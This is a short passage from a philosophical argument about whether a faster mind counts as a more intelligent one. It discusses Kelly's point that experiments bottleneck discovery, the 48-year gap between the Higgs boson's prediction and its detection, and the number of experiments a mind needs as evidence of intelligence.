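In Kelly's example, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's still need a collider. His objection applies to better minds as well as faster ones, so it can't show that speed is a lesser kind of intelligence. In a laboratory with instant results, the fast mind would finish its 100 experiments in about a minute instead of 100 weeks, but it would be no cleverer. The delay limits the mind's power, meaning what it can achieve in a given time.

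Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk uses this example to argue that a prediction becomes knowledge only after a test confirms it. Even if he is right, the 48-year wait was due to the difficulty of building the equipment, not to any lack of intelligence in the people who made the prediction.

The number of experiments a mind needs is better evidence of intelligence, because it depends on what the mind chooses to test and how much it learns from each result. A fast mind that gives the same answers as an ordinary mind, only sooner, still needs 100 experiments, while the better mind needs 20. If the fast mind used its waiting time to plan more carefully and needed only 40, anyone reading its notebook would think it was a better scientist than the ordinary mind. But an ordinary mind that could spend 19,000 years on each choice might have run the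 same 40 experiments.
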